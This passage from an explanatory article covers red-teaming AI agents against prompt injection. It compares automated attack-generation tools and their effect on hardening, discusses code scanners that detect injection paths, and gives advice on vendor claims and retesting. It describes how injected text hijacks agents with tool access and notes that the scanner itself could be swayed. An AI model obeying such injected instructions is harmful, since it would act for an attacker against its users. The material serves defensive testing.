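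He and colleagues had a model describe how each injection worked, grouped the descriptions into techniques, and measured how well those techniques explained attacks that were new to the tools. RL-Hammer's collection soon stopped improving on this measure, and PISmith's stagnated or got worse. PIPETTE's tool, which is rewarded for finding new techniques, kept improving. It also produced the largest collection and the strongest defence, so a large collection is not in itself harmful.

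He and colleagues say repetition is probably part of the cause. The collections also differ in other ways, and nobody has checked the model's grading of techniques against human judgement.

The sample was also small. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives the main result as 19 hijacked tasks versus 11, out of 40. He adds that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them with the unprotected model, so the rates are higher than a random set would give.

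Because both versions faced the same 40 tasks, McNemar's test would apply, but its result depends on how many tasks both versions failed. If all 11 were among the 19, the p-value would be 0.008. If none were, it would be 0.20. The researchers repeated the comparison in three other settings, using the other training method and another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The gap there was only one or two tasks, and in one setting PISmith's collection gave the better defence. The experiment is a good reason to distrust a raw count of attacks, though it can't give a reliable estimate of how much repetition weakens a defence.

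A test suite, like a training set, can have many examples but too little variety. AutoPI distinguishes an attack tool's success rate from its coverage, which is the number of different techniques it can make work, and a team should report both. Tests of a code scanner should include false reassurances, forged tool output, misleading errors, text that provokes a refusal, padding and hostile project settings, since a thousand variations on a false comment would leave most of these untested.

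Hardening can also damage ordinary performance, so the team has to repeat the clean test afterwards. After fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's collection, Llama-3.1-8B completed 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. PIPETTE's training method avoided this loss on the same model.

### Scanning an agent's code for injection flaws

Some weaknesses are visible in an agent's code before anyone attacks it. In October 2026, GitHub released a preview of a scan for AI applications. According to ilsoftware.it's *GitHub tratta gli agenti AI come software vulnerabile*, the scan checks proposed changes for ways untrusted text could reach a model with access to tools, data or company services. It also looks for code that could expose sensitive information and for agents with more power than their job requires.

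The scan uses a language model, so it can cover programming languages that nobody has written rules for. Conventional static analysis is starting to cover the same problem. CodeQL 2.26.0 added prompt injection detection, according to AInauten's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection*.

GitHub's preview has practical limits. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* explains that a team has to enable the preview separately from the company's general AI scan. ilsoftware.it reports that the preview's findings can't block a merge and that it skips changes submitted from forks, which are separate copies of a repository. Strangers usually contribute through forks, so the maintainers of an open-source agent need another check for the changes they have most reason to distrust. The scanner is also a model that reads code, so misleading text in that code might influence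 it.

A scan like this can show that issue text reaches a model with shell access, but not how often an attack along that path would succeed or whether the sandbox would contain the damage. It may also miss anything outside the code it reads, such as a token in the organisation's settings that has more permissions than it needs. It is most useful at the start of a test, when the team can turn each reported path into an attack to try.

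AInauten advises trying CodeQL's new rules on known unsafe examples before letting them block a release. The two versions of the review bot described earlier would be good test cases. The scanner should flag the original for letting a stranger's text reach a shell and credentials, and should not raise the same warnings about the redesign.

### What to ask a vendor and when to test again

A claim such as "blocks 99% of attacks" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. The vendor should report how many cases it tested, how many attempts it made on each, and the number of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. It should also describe what the attackers could see, whether they knew the defence, whether they could revise their attacks, and when they had to stop. If the vendor advertises thousands of attacks, Zorz suggests asking how many were really the same attack.

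The buyer should also ask which parts of the product the vendor attacked. A test of the model alone leaves out the harness, where several of the worst failures occurred. It also leaves out protections such as strict permissions, which might make the product safer than its model's score suggests. The vendor should measure performance with and without attacks on the same version with the same settings. Otherwise it could take its security figure from a cautious configuration and its accuracy figure from a permissive one.

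A low attack success rate can also reflect a weak model. Before any hardening, He and colleagues' stronger search broke 17.5% of the tasks with Llama-3.1-8B and 92.5% with GPT-OSS-20B. Llama also did poorly on its ordinary tasks, and an agent that often fails at those may also fail to carry out the attacker's task. Vendors should therefore report the attack success rate for the same model without the defence, so that buyers can see what the defence contributes.

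Ideally, the contract lets the buyer attack a test copy, using its own people or an independent firm. Even a well-run test that finds nothing shows only that those attackers failed within that budget. In PIPETTE's case, the two searches broke at most 10% of the 40 tasks on any of the three models tested, but the attacker was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues expect that searches with a larger budget might do better.

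A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompts, tools, permissions and filters that was tested. A team can keep its old attacks as a fixed suite and rerun them after every change, which takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has returned. The team needs a new adaptive test when the model changes, when the agent gains a tool, a permission or a source of input, or when somebody publishes a technique that the last test didn't cover. A provider may update a hosted model without the customer doing anything, so the fixed suite should also run on a schedule.

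After a fix, the attacker should be told what changed and get another turn, because a fix can show where to look next, as it did for Meged. The team should also withhold some attacks from the developers, because a system tuned against the whole suite will pass it even if it has become no harder to attack.
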